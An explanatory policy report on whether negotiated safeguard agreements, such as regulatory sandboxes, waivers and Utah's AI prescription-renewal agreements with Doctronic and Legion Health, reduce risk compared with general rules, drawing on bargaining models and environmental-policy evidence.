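# Do negotiated safeguard agreements between regulators and companies reduce risk?

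## What is a negotiated safeguard agreement, and what would count as reducing risk?

A negotiated safeguard agreement is a set of terms that a regulator and one company settle for one product. The terms cover what the company may do and which protections it must keep while doing it. The company is the deployer, meaning it puts the product into use, whether or not it built the underlying technology. In most regulation, a legislature or agency instead writes one rule that every company in the market has to follow. Individual terms become attractive when a product fits the existing rules badly, for instance when a law assumes that a licensed human makes a decision and a company wants software to make it.

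The best-known version comes from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. In this program, selected companies test products on real customers for a limited time under agreed conditions. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The FCA started from default terms and changed them for each firm. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018) lists the defaults as a test of three to six months, enough customers to produce useful statistics, and clear information for those customers about the test and any compensation. By the early 2020s, more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes, according to *Operationalising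 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025).

### What the regulator gives

Agreements differ most in what the regulator offers: advice, a promise not to enforce, a conditional waiver, or plain cooperation.

The smallest concession a regulator can make to a company is advice. In a pre-submission, a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for feedback on the evidence it plans to collect before it applies to market a medical device. The company still has to apply, and the FDA can refuse the application.

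In a no-action letter, the regulator or its staff states that it does not intend to act against a described activity. The rule still applies to the recipient, as it does to everyone else, but the recipient no longer expects that regulator to enforce it, so long as the facts match the description.

A conditional waiver lifts named rules for one company, for a limited time, in return for safeguards. Many sandboxes work this way, as does Utah's regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between the state and a company using AI. Chapter 553 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) sets out a similar arrangement. An applicant describes its AI system, assesses the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, submits a plan for mitigating harm during the test, and proves that it complies with federal AI law. If the state's Department of Information Resources and the agency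 that would normally regulate the business both approve, the company may test and deploy the system without the usual license for up to 36 months, which the department can extend for good cause. Neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a waived rule, though one subchapter of the state's AI law remains enforceable regardless of the waiver. The company must report quarterly on the system's performance, risk mitigation and user feedback. An agency that finds an undue risk to public safety can recommend removing the company from the program.

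Cooperation involves no legal relief. Most testing agreements between governments and the developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time) are of this kind. The developer gives government testers access to a model, the testers share what they find, and there is usually no rule to waive.

Real programs do not always fit one form. The European Union's AI Act tells member states to set up sandboxes for AI, and scholars disagree about what those sandboxes can offer. Ahern lists the inability to relax legal rules as one reason companies may stay away. Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may grant temporary derogations under certain conditions, for example from documentation or logging duties. The position on fines is clearer. The law firm WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains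 that a participant that keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fine for infringing the Act, but remains liable for damage to third parties. The authority can also suspend the test if a significant risk cannot be effectively mitigated. This arrangement looks more like advice with a promise not to fine than like a waiver.

Governments have so far been quicker to write laws for AI sandboxes than to set them up. The AI Act originally required every member state to have one running by August 2, 2026. A year before that date, only Spain did, and sixteen states had communicated no plans, according to European Parliament research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The deadline is now August 2, 2027, as the Council of the EU announced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Texas statute took effect in January 2026,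 but Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reports that appointments to the council that the department must consult were still pending in August. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the federal SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask agencies to waive federal regulations for up to two years, with as many as four renewals, but no waiver could affect federal statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue, according to Kraus (2026) in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, as Policy Soup's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) shows, and it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

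### Safer than what?

Whether an agreement reduces risk depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. There are three plausible baselines, and people who argue about these agreements often assume different ones without noticing.

One baseline for comparison is the existing rule, enforced in full. Under it, the company either keeps its new product off the market or sells a version that complies. Critics of waivers tend to use this baseline because a waiver removes a protection that the public has, at least on paper.

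Another baseline is deployment with no rule, where the company releases the product with whatever safeguards it chooses. Compared with this, almost any binding condition looks like a gain, unless the agreement also leads to a much larger deployment.

The last comparison is with a new general rule, written for the product and binding on every company that sells it. This comparison is often the most demanding, and also the most hypothetical, because the rule does not exist yet.

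The right baseline is what would have happened without the agreement, which depends partly on enforcement. A ban that nobody enforces protects the public about as little as having no rule. Finding the baseline therefore requires both reading the waived law and judging the background threat, which is the rule, penalty or ban the company would actually have faced if the talks had failed.

### Counting the harm

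For any baseline, the quantity to compare is the same:

*total harm = (number of uses × harm per use) + harm from going without the product*

Regulators and companies mostly talk about harm per use, which can be badly misleading because total harm can rise even as harm per use falls. In an invented example, people use an older, compliant version of a medical AI service 100,000 times a year under the existing rule, with 5 harms per 10,000 uses, or 50 harms a year. Under an agreement, the company releases a cheaper version with better safeguards, and the rate falls by 40 percent to 3 harms per 10,000 uses. But people now use the service 300,000 times a year, so total harm rises by 80 percent to 90 harms.

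This does not yet show that the agreement was a mistake. The additional 200,000 uses meet needs that would otherwise have gone unmet, and going without can hurt people too. The agreement causes 40 more harms through use, so it breaks even if going without causes 40 harms across those 200,000 occasions, or 2 per 10,000. Above that figure the agreement reduces total harm; below it, the agreement adds to it. (If those people would have turned to some other service instead, the harm from that service belongs in the same term.)

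We can compare the agreement with all three baselines by assuming that there are 300,000 occasions of need in a year and that going without causes 1 harm per 10,000.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Harms from use | Harms from going without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 300,000 | 3 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Existing rule, enforced in full | 100,000 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
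| No rule | 300,000 | 6 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| New general rule | 250,000 | 2 | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The same agreement halves the harm compared with no rule and raises it by more than a quarter compared with the existing rule. A company can truthfully cite the first comparison and a critic the second. The ranking also depends on how much harm going without causes. If it causes 4 harms per 10,000 instead of 1, the total under the existing rule rises to 130, which is higher than the total under the agreement.

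Timing also matters, especially for the general rule. Suppose the rule takes three years to write. If the product spreads with no rule in the meantime, there are 595 harms over four years, compared with 360 under an agreement that runs throughout. If the regulator enforces the existing rule until the new one is ready, there are 265, and the agreement again looks like the worse choice. An argument that a general rule would be better is therefore incomplete without an account of what happens before the rule arrives.

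Actual programs collect little of the data this calculation needs. The Texas statute calls for performance metrics and an annual report to the legislature on the "overall performance and impact" of the systems tested, but not for an estimate of what would have happened under the waived rules. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. She reports a positive link with investment in financial technology and mixed findings on competition, but neither is a count of harms.

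### Learning as a separate benefit

An agreement can also reduce risk indirectly, by teaching the regulator something that improves later rules. This benefit should be counted separately, because an agreement can increase risk directly while reducing it indirectly. A trial might cause 20 additional harms and still be worth it if what the regulator learns lowers the rate at every company from 3 harms per 10,000 uses to 2, which would prevent 100 harms over a million later uses. In such a trial, some people bear a risk for the benefit of others, which is one reason the FCA's default terms included telling customers about the test.

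Nobody can claim this benefit unless the trial is large enough to reveal the harm and somebody would notice the harm if it occurred. Rare harms require a large trial. At 3 harms per 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 74 percent chance of producing no harm at all. At 5 per 10,000, the chance is still about 61 percent, so a trial without harm barely helps to tell the two rates apart. As a rule of thumb, *n* uses without harm exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 3/*n*. Excluding rates above 3 per 10,000 therefore takes roughly 10,000 uses without harm.

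The regulator or legislature then has to apply the lesson correctly. Under the SANDBOX Act, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would send Congress a yearly list of regulations to repeal or amend, which both chambers could adopt by simple majorities. Kraus objects that the bill does nothing to favor adapting a rule over scrapping it. He suggests that self-driving cars, for example, arguably need new standards rather than none. Some old rules probably do protect nobody, though, and those could be dropped without reducing safety.

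### Why the numbers can mislead

Even a regulator that sets out to measure all this faces three problems, whatever form the agreement takes.

Information asymmetry means that the company knows more about its product's risks than the regulator does, because the company runs the tests, holds the records and usually writes the reports. The SANDBOX Act would require participants to notify regulators of harm within 72 hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. Such deadlines have a limited effect because a company cannot report a harm it has not detected, and it may have little reason to look hard.

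A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because a program admitted safer companies rather than making them safer. Suppose companies in a sandbox cause 2 harms per 10,000 uses and companies outside cause 4. If the admitted companies would have caused 2 anyway, the sandbox has not reduced their rate of harm. Selection effects are likely wherever admission requires a credible safety plan, because the companies able to write one were probably more careful already.

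Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads regulation to consistently serve the industry over the public. Firm-by-firm terms give a company something specific to lobby for, and outsiders may find them harder to follow than a published rule. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin criticizes the SANDBOX Act on these grounds, calling it a way to dispense political favors by exempting individual businesses. The bill's appeal procedure gives some support to this concern, because a company could appeal an agency's refusal of a waiver to the White House science office, which would make the final decision.

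## When does bargaining yield more safety than a general rule?

A company accepts safeguards when it expects them to cost less than having no deal. The safeguards a regulator can negotiate therefore depend largely on the threat the company faces without one. Economists developed this theory for pollution, where the data are also best.

### When a law is only a threat

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a company that may face a new law if it rejects an agreement. The company accepts the agreement if it costs no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. The regulator likewise compares the safety gained from the agreement with the safety gained from the law multiplied by that probability.

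Suppose that safeguards come in levels and that level *q* costs the company *q*², so each level adds more cost than the one before. A proposed law with a 25 percent chance of passing would require level 10, which costs 100. Without a deal, the company expects to pay 0.25 × 100 = 25, so it will accept anything up to level 5, which costs 25. The regulator values each level equally and expects 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 levels without a deal, so it will refuse anything lower. Any agreement must therefore fall between levels 2.5 and 5.

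Bargaining power decides where in that range it falls. If the company can make a single final offer, it offers 2.5. It then spends 6.25 instead of an expected 25, and the public gets no more than it would have got, on average, by waiting for the law. If the regulator can make the final offer, it asks for 5, and the company is no better off than if it had taken its chances. The range itself moves with the strength of the threat:

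| Chance that the law passes | Lowest level the regulator accepts | Highest level the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 64% | 6.4 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Without a threat of legislation, the company won't agree to any safeguards, though it may adopt those that pay for themselves. Even a weak threat gets the regulator something, because the first few levels of safeguards cost the company little. When the law is possible but not certain to pass, every agreement in the range is at least as safe as gambling on its passage, but less safe than the law itself.

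An earlier working paper, Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows more generally that a deal that benefits both sides always exists when there is one company, and that a stronger threat usually brings stricter terms.

The regulator's position is weaker if passing a law takes effort. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator can raise the chance of a law by spending resources on it. A deal saves those resources, so the regulator will settle for less safety. If the resources saved are worth as much to the regulator as one level of safety, the bottom of the range in the example drops from 2.5 to 1.5, while the top stays at 5.

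Fleckinger and Glachant also let the company move first. If it adopts modest safeguards on its own, the regulator has less to gain from a law, which can weaken the threat of one. Suppose the company adopts level 1 unprompted and the chance of the law falls from 25 to 15 percent. The highest safeguard level it will accept in a later agreement then falls from 5 to about 4. In their model, such self-regulation leaves society worse off when an agreement follows, even though some safeguards arrive sooner.

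A general rule binds every company, but each company decides for itself whether to sign an agreement. In their working paper, Segerson and Miceli warn of free-riding. If the agreements other companies sign are enough to prevent the law, the remaining company does best by not signing. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when a regulator bargains with several companies in one market, the one most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome.

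Some models are even less favorable to agreements. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) assumed that the polluter lobbies the legislature and that the agreement is not legally binding. Under those assumptions, the agreement never reaches the level that would be best for society, although it still improves on the legislation. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997) could not rule out agreements that both raise companies' costs and reduce social welfare. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggested that governments may turn to agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition has made a tax impossible. If that is the usual reason for agreements, they will tend to appear where the threat of legislation is weakest.

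### When a ban is already in force

Fleckinger and Glachant note that a regulator that legislates first and negotiates afterwards removes the company's incentive to sign. This is true when the deal only adds to what the law requires. In a waiver deal, the regulator can offer relief from the law, so a company that already faces the law will still negotiate.

Suppose safeguards cost the same as before, but a ban keeps the product off the market, and the company expects a profit of 64 from selling it, before paying for safeguards. The company will now accept any safeguard level up to 8, which costs 64. The regulator only has to be willing to leave the ban in place. It doesn't need a pending bill or allies in the legislature.

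The regulator's own minimum is harder to find. It is the level of safeguards that would leave the public as safe as the ban does, counting the harm from going without the product. If that level is 6, deals between 6 and 8 benefit both sides. If the company expects a profit of only 30, it can afford no more than level 5.5, so there is no deal and the ban rightly stays.

A careless regulator does more damage when a ban already exists than when a law is only threatened. With no law in place, an agreement on level 1 is a poor deal but still gives the public more protection than it had before. If there is already a ban, the company will gladly sign an agreement on level 4, which leaves people less safe than the ban did.

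All this assumes that the ban is effectively enforced. If a company had a 50% chance of getting away with ignoring the ban and paid no fine when caught, it could expect a profit of 32 without a waiver. It would then pay only the other 32 for permission, which buys about level 5.7. Weak enforcement reduces the regulator's bargaining power and also lowers the baseline that a deal has to match.

However, a company will accept stricter safeguards in exchange for a waiver if its competitors do not have one, so a regulator can demand the most from the first company it negotiates with. If later waivers cut the expected profit from 64 to 36, the highest safeguard level each company will accept drops from 8 to 6. But *Tailored regulation*, a study of site-specific environmental standards, warns that such deals let selected companies operate under different rules from their competitors, and that this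 advantage could reduce welfare even when the environment is no worse off.

### The UK's climate change agreements

The best evidence on what regulators get in return for relief concerns energy use rather than safety. In April 2001 the UK began taxing businesses' energy use through the Climate Change Levy. Companies in certain energy-intensive industries could cut the tax by 80 percent if they signed a Climate Change Agreement with a target for energy use or carbon emissions. The government negotiated each industry's target with its trade association, and further agreements set targets for single sites or groups of sites.

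In bargaining terms, climate change agreements are closer to waivers than to voluntary agreements, the label used in the Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* progress report. The tax was certain, and the agreements gave relief from it. The natural test is therefore whether the targets saved as much energy as the full tax would have.

Martin, de Preux and Wagner ran that test on the first scheme in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (2014), using data up to 2004. The levy added about 15 percent to a typical business's energy bill, compared with about 3 percent for a business with an agreement. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead because the plants that signed were on average older, larger and more energy-intensive.

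The researchers got around this by using the eligibility rules. A plant could join only if it carried out an activity that an older pollution law already covered. Making glass containers qualified, for instance, while recycling them did not, although both take a great deal of energy. The researchers could therefore use differences in tax rates that came from eligibility, which companies had little chance to influence. Eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends before the tax began.

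Plants that paid the full tax did better than plants with agreements. Their energy spending as a share of output fell by about 17 percent relative to plants with agreements, and their electricity use by about 20 percent. (The paper gives 22.6 percent for electricity, which is the logarithmic estimate read directly as a percentage.) Without the correction for which plants signed agreements, the difference in electricity use is only about 3 percent and not statistically significant, which would suggest that the agreements did roughly as well as the tax.

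The electricity estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 36 percent. The result for carbon dioxide is weaker. Martin and colleagues put the reduction between 8.4 and 22.6 percent, but the lower figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The upper figure assumes that emissions fell in proportion to electricity use, though some plants may have switched to dirtier fuels.

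The study also has no group of plants with neither the full tax nor an agreement, so it cannot show whether the agreements saved any energy. It does show that the government gave up a policy that worked better. The researchers roughly estimate that applying the tax without discounts would have cut electricity use across manufacturing by at least 13 percent. The government offered the discount to protect companies from foreign competition, but the study found no significant effect of the full tax on jobs, output or plant closures. It could, however, have missed small losses.

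The government had plenty to bargain with. A study it commissioned put the revenue lost to the discount at £366 million in 2003, and in principle companies would have accepted targets that cost them nearly that much. Martin and colleagues give several reasons why the actual targets were so much weaker:

- The government expected energy efficiency to improve by 4.8 percent over the decade anyway, which made an average target of 11 percent look demanding. Another forecast put the improvement at 9.5 percent without any policy, and a third at 11.5 percent once it included the effect of the levy.
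- More than two thirds of the industries chose a baseline year before 2000, and some went back as far as 1990. They could therefore count savings they had made before the agreements existed.
- A site that missed its target kept the discount if its industry as a whole had met its own. About 250 sites or groups of sites benefited from this in 2004.
- Companies could ask for easier targets afterwards, for example if their output had fallen or they had moved to products that take more energy to make.

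By 2002 the industries were reporting annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, against a target of 2.5 million for 2010. A steep fall in steel production explained much of that, but other industries also beat their targets comfortably. But the UK's National Audit Office, which reviewed results up to December 2006, concluded that only some of the reported savings would not have happened anyway, and that some targets could have been more challenging.

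Information asymmetry explains much of this, because a company that revealed how cheaply it could save energy would have invited a tougher target. Politics probably explains some of the rest, since a government worried about competitiveness is reluctant to bargain hard.

A second scheme began in 2013 with stricter terms. Each site or group of sites had to meet its own target, usually measured against a 2008 baseline, and one that fell short had to pay a fee, initially £12 per tonne of carbon dioxide, to keep its discount. Under the first scheme, companies could make up a shortfall by buying emission allowances, which cost £2 to £4 per tonne for most of the period.

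BEIS's *Evaluation of the second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), commissioned by the UK's business and energy department, found that sites with agreements used at least 4 percent less electricity than similar sites that paid the full levy. The difference was 11 percent in industries that had qualified because they were energy-intensive and exposed to trade. It also found that the agreements made more difference where targets were challenging.

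The 4 percent may be too high. The evaluators left out about 15 percent of the participating units, those that had paid to cover a shortfall of more than 20 percent of their emissions, because they judged that the scheme had influenced them less. Excluding these worst performers makes the average look better. In the evaluation's survey, 49 percent of the participants that had acted on energy efficiency said they would have taken all the same steps under the full levy, and only 6 percent said they would have done nothing. A companion test on whole industries, in Cambridge Econometrics' *Evaluation of second Climate Change Agreements scheme*, found no additional statistically significant effect on energy consumption, although such a coarse test could easily miss an effect of this size.

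Even so, the two schemes shared a legal form and a tax, and the one with individual accountability and a heavier penalty for failure seems to have performed better. The evaluations used different methods and covered different years, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the stricter terms. Still, the bargaining model predicts an improvement when the regulator demands more of what companies can afford.

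### Do other agreements do better?

The poor results of the UK's first scheme were fairly typical. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) drew on case studies and concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". It covered a wider class of policies than negotiated agreements, so its findings don't establish how well agreements backed by a strong threat perform.

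Segerson's (2018) review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat of regulation. The evidence remains mixed, partly because companies choose whether to take part. For example, a US program in the early 1990s asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, and economists still disagree about whether it caused the reductions that followed.

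The most encouraging counterexample is Denmark, which also offered companies relief from an energy tax in return for negotiated commitments. A 2002 evaluation found that the agreements improved energy efficiency. Martin and colleagues think the difference from their own result may come from the design of the Danish policy, or from the Danish study not correcting for companies that signed up because they already expected their energy use to change. Such a correction can matter a lot, as it did in their own data.

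### The case for tailored terms

Defenders of negotiated terms argue that general rules often prescribe a method that suits most sites, but that a company with an unusual site might get more protection for the same money if allowed to spend it differently.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that a rule in force requires level 10, at a cost of 100. At one unusual site, the company could reach any level for 64 percent of the normal cost if it were free to choose its own methods. It could then reach level 10 for 64, or level 12.5 for 100. Any agreement strictly between those levels would be safer than the rule and save the company money. Bargaining can therefore yield more safety here than a fully enforced general rule, which no deal in the first example could do. The regulator still has to be able to tell when a company is offering less than level 10, and refuse it.

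The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried bargaining in Project XL ("eXcellence and Leadership"), which the Clinton administration announced in 1995. EPA argued that prescriptive rules can sometimes cost more and achieve less. Companies could propose their own way of working at a particular site, and the agency would relax its requirements in exchange for better environmental results than full compliance would produce. Companies also had to involve local people and other interested groups, monitor and report the results, and avoid shifting risk onto others. The administration planned 50 pilot projects.

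The program's central condition, "superior environmental performance," was hard to define. Critics wanted a single definition for all projects, disclosure of the assumptions behind each proposal, and limits on trading less of one pollutant for more of another. If a company cuts air pollution but discharges more into a river, somebody has to decide how to weigh the two before judging whether it has done better than the rule. Two years into the program, EPA (1997) issued a notice to clarify what it meant by superior performance, flexibility and stakeholder involvement. In its own booklet on the program, the agency acknowledges that it faced difficult issues in the early stages.

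The law was another obstacle. *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL*, a critique from 1996, quotes a motto among the agency's staff: "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL." Companies most valued permission to depart from rules that were still in force. A regulator without clear authority to grant that permission has less to offer in a negotiation, even when the company's proposal is good.

In a later progress report, EPA listed seven projects that had been in place for a year or more, and stated that all of them were showing benefits for the environment as well as cost savings or operational benefits for the companies. That is consistent with the defenders' case, but EPA ran the program, and seven volunteers are a small and probably favorable sample. EPA thought the program was most valuable for showing how to improve the general system, and reported that it had begun to build successful ideas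 from the projects into its regulations and permits, where they could also reach companies that had never negotiated an agreement.

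## What do Utah's AI agreements waive and require?

Without an agreement, the main legal threat to a company in Utah is professional licensing law, which lets only licensed clinicians make decisions about prescriptions. A company that wants software to make those decisions needs the state to waive or relax that restriction.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs a sandbox, officially called the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, where it studies AI products. It also negotiates regulatory mitigation agreements with companies. Before November 30 each year, it reports to a legislative committee on its findings and the changes to the law it recommends.

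### The statute and its 2026 amendment

The office can relax a rule only if the agency that enforces it also signs the agreement. In health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, 2026, requires the head of the enforcing agency to sign.

To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the product responsibly, that it can monitor and minimize the risks it has identified, and that the size and length of the trial suit those risks. It must also show potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement. This standard is weaker than EPA's in Project XL, which required superior performance. Utah can approve a product that is less safe than the existing rule requires if benefits such as convenience might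 make up for it. *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the office's guide for the public, makes the standard sound stricter by saying that the likely benefits have to outweigh the risks.

Each agreement must set limits on use, list the safeguards and specify the relief granted. The amendment added two more compulsory terms, disclosures to consumers and reporting that the office can audit. It also made limits on the number and types of users and on the geographic area optional rather than compulsory.

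An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The 2024 act allowed one 12-month extension and the amendment allows two, so a company can now operate under relaxed rules for up to three years. Texas allows the same period before any extension. The amendment also introduced joint interpretation agreements, which clarify how a law applies to an AI product instead of relaxing it.

The amendment requires the office to audit companies regularly while their agreements last, but lets the office decide how often and by what method. According to the public guide, the audits are based on the reports that the agreement requires, so the auditor starts from the company's own data. The amendment also removed an earlier duty to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office and the licensing agency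 still approve benchmarks before signing, although the statute no longer requires this.

The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it. This gives the office considerable bargaining power after signing, because it can ask for stricter terms and cancel if the company refuses.

### What the state waived for Doctronic

The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a company that runs an online AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians. The office published the contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, although all three parties had signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. The contract lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for Utah residents. Deseret News (2026) reported that the service went live in December 2025.

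As the central concession, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's AI authorizes a renewal. The promise works much like a no-action letter, but it is part of a contract with conditions. It covers nothing else on Doctronic's website and applies only while the company complies with the agreement.

The contract also changes how Utah's telehealth law applies to Doctronic's AI. Telehealth providers normally have duties such as documenting a patient's relevant history and symptoms and making referrals when needed. The AI counts as meeting several of these duties if it follows the steps in Doctronic's own proposal. It is exempt from the law's requirement to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

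Another clause protects the licensed professional named as the prescriber on each renewal. The Division will not discipline that person merely for being the named prescriber, provided they have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which calls the named physician an "accountable practitioner" and says the licensing standards for clinicians are unchanged. Once the AI can issue renewals without prior review, a clinician could be the prescriber for a renewal they never saw, and the Division would not discipline them for that alone.

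Patients, other members of the public and the rest of the state government can still sue. Doctronic must cover any claims against the office and the Division that arise from its work under the waiver. The 2025 text requires "financial resources" but has no insurance clause. According to the FAQ, the office's agreements require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

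Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws remain in force, as does federal law. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox cannot waive federal requirements. She was discussing a later pilot and asked whether its software was a medical device that needed FDA review before launch. The office says its agreements change only state law and don't interfere with the FDA's authority, which leaves her question to the company and the FDA.

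### What Doctronic promised

Most of the safeguards come from a ten-page proposal that Doctronic wrote and the parties attached to the contract. The company must follow it, and the office's director can approve amendments in writing. Although the proposal serves as a safety protocol, it is partly a sales pitch and describes Doctronic's product as the world's best AI health assistant.

To renew a prescription, a patient verifies their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness, laboratory tests and whether the drug is working. If it finds the renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.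 It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Cases that must go to a physician include those with a newer prescription at a different dose, conflicting information, or signs of a complication from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The proposal refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but doesn't specify them. It also limits how many times a patient can renew a prescription before seeing a clinician, but doesn't give the limit for any drug.

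The contract lists the permitted drugs, 191 of them according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The proposal rules out controlled substances. The permitted drugs still vary a lot in risk, from vitamin supplements and melatonin to antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

Before the AI handles a request, Doctronic has to tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The company can't sell the data or use it for advertising, even after removing names.

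Every month the company must report how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the share of the AI's decisions that the reviewer endorsed (the agreement rate). It must also submit complaints, a redacted random sample of cases, and any adverse health outcome it "becomes aware" of. The contract sets no deadline for reporting adverse outcomes and does not require the company to follow up with patients to look for them.

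If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement ends and the Division can enforce the law as usual. There is no separate fine, so the main penalty is losing the agreement.

The agreement requires Doctronic to follow "any other safeguards prescribed by the Office". This gives the state more control than the rest of the text suggests, because the office can add protections without negotiating them.

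### From full review to sampling

The proposal relaxes human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyzes escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

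The waiver is worth little to Doctronic in the first phase, because a licensed physician still approves each renewal. It becomes commercially valuable in the second phase, when the AI can issue renewals by itself. The state can therefore ask for the most when Doctronic moves to that phase.

The original text lists measures for each phase, including the share of requests the AI approves, the agreement rate, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. On a literal reading, the pilot moves to the next phase once enough patients have used it, regardless of how well the AI has performed.

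The regulators have since read it more strictly. In April 2026, replying to objections from the state's medical board, the heads of the office and the Division wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase begins. Their letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), also stresses the office's power to modify or cancel the pilot. But "consistent safety" still has no numerical threshold, so the company can't know in advance what will satisfy the office, and outsiders can't check whether the office held to its standard.

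Legion Health's March 2026 agreement with the state fixed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the terms, Legion's AI can renew only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. It can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours", which could mean three working days.

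Legion needs an agreement rate above 98 percent on its first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before issue, and above 99 percent on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. This allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second.

A mediocre system, with decisions that physicians would endorse 97 percent of the time in the long run, would have about a 13 percent chance of passing the first test by luck. The second test is harder, and even a system with a long-run rate of 98 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing it. However, Legion faces the second test only after its AI has started issuing renewals without prior review, so some patients may already have taken the drugs that a reviewer objects to.

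### How the state changed Doctronic's terms

The most important amendment changes how the pilot moves past its first phase. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, although the signed text sets the threshold in patients.

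This fixes a serious flaw in the old rule, under which the first 250 cases could have been mostly blood pressure pills and the AI could then have renewed blood thinners after being tested on hardly any. The change also makes the supervised phase much longer. The drug list has about nine classes, and if the groups follow them, physicians will have to check about 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error in one group would only rule out serious error rates above about 1.2 percent for that group.

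The office has also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and flecainide. Butalbital is a sedative in some headache pills and can cause dependence. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can trigger dangerous ones. Both were on the list that the regulators accepted in October 2025, which suggests that the original review missed fairly obvious candidates for exclusion.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides that the office prepared for the medical board, lists other changes, including third-party checks on the data that Doctronic reports, better requirements for health records and continuity of care, and new wording in the company's terms and conditions to clarify who is liable.

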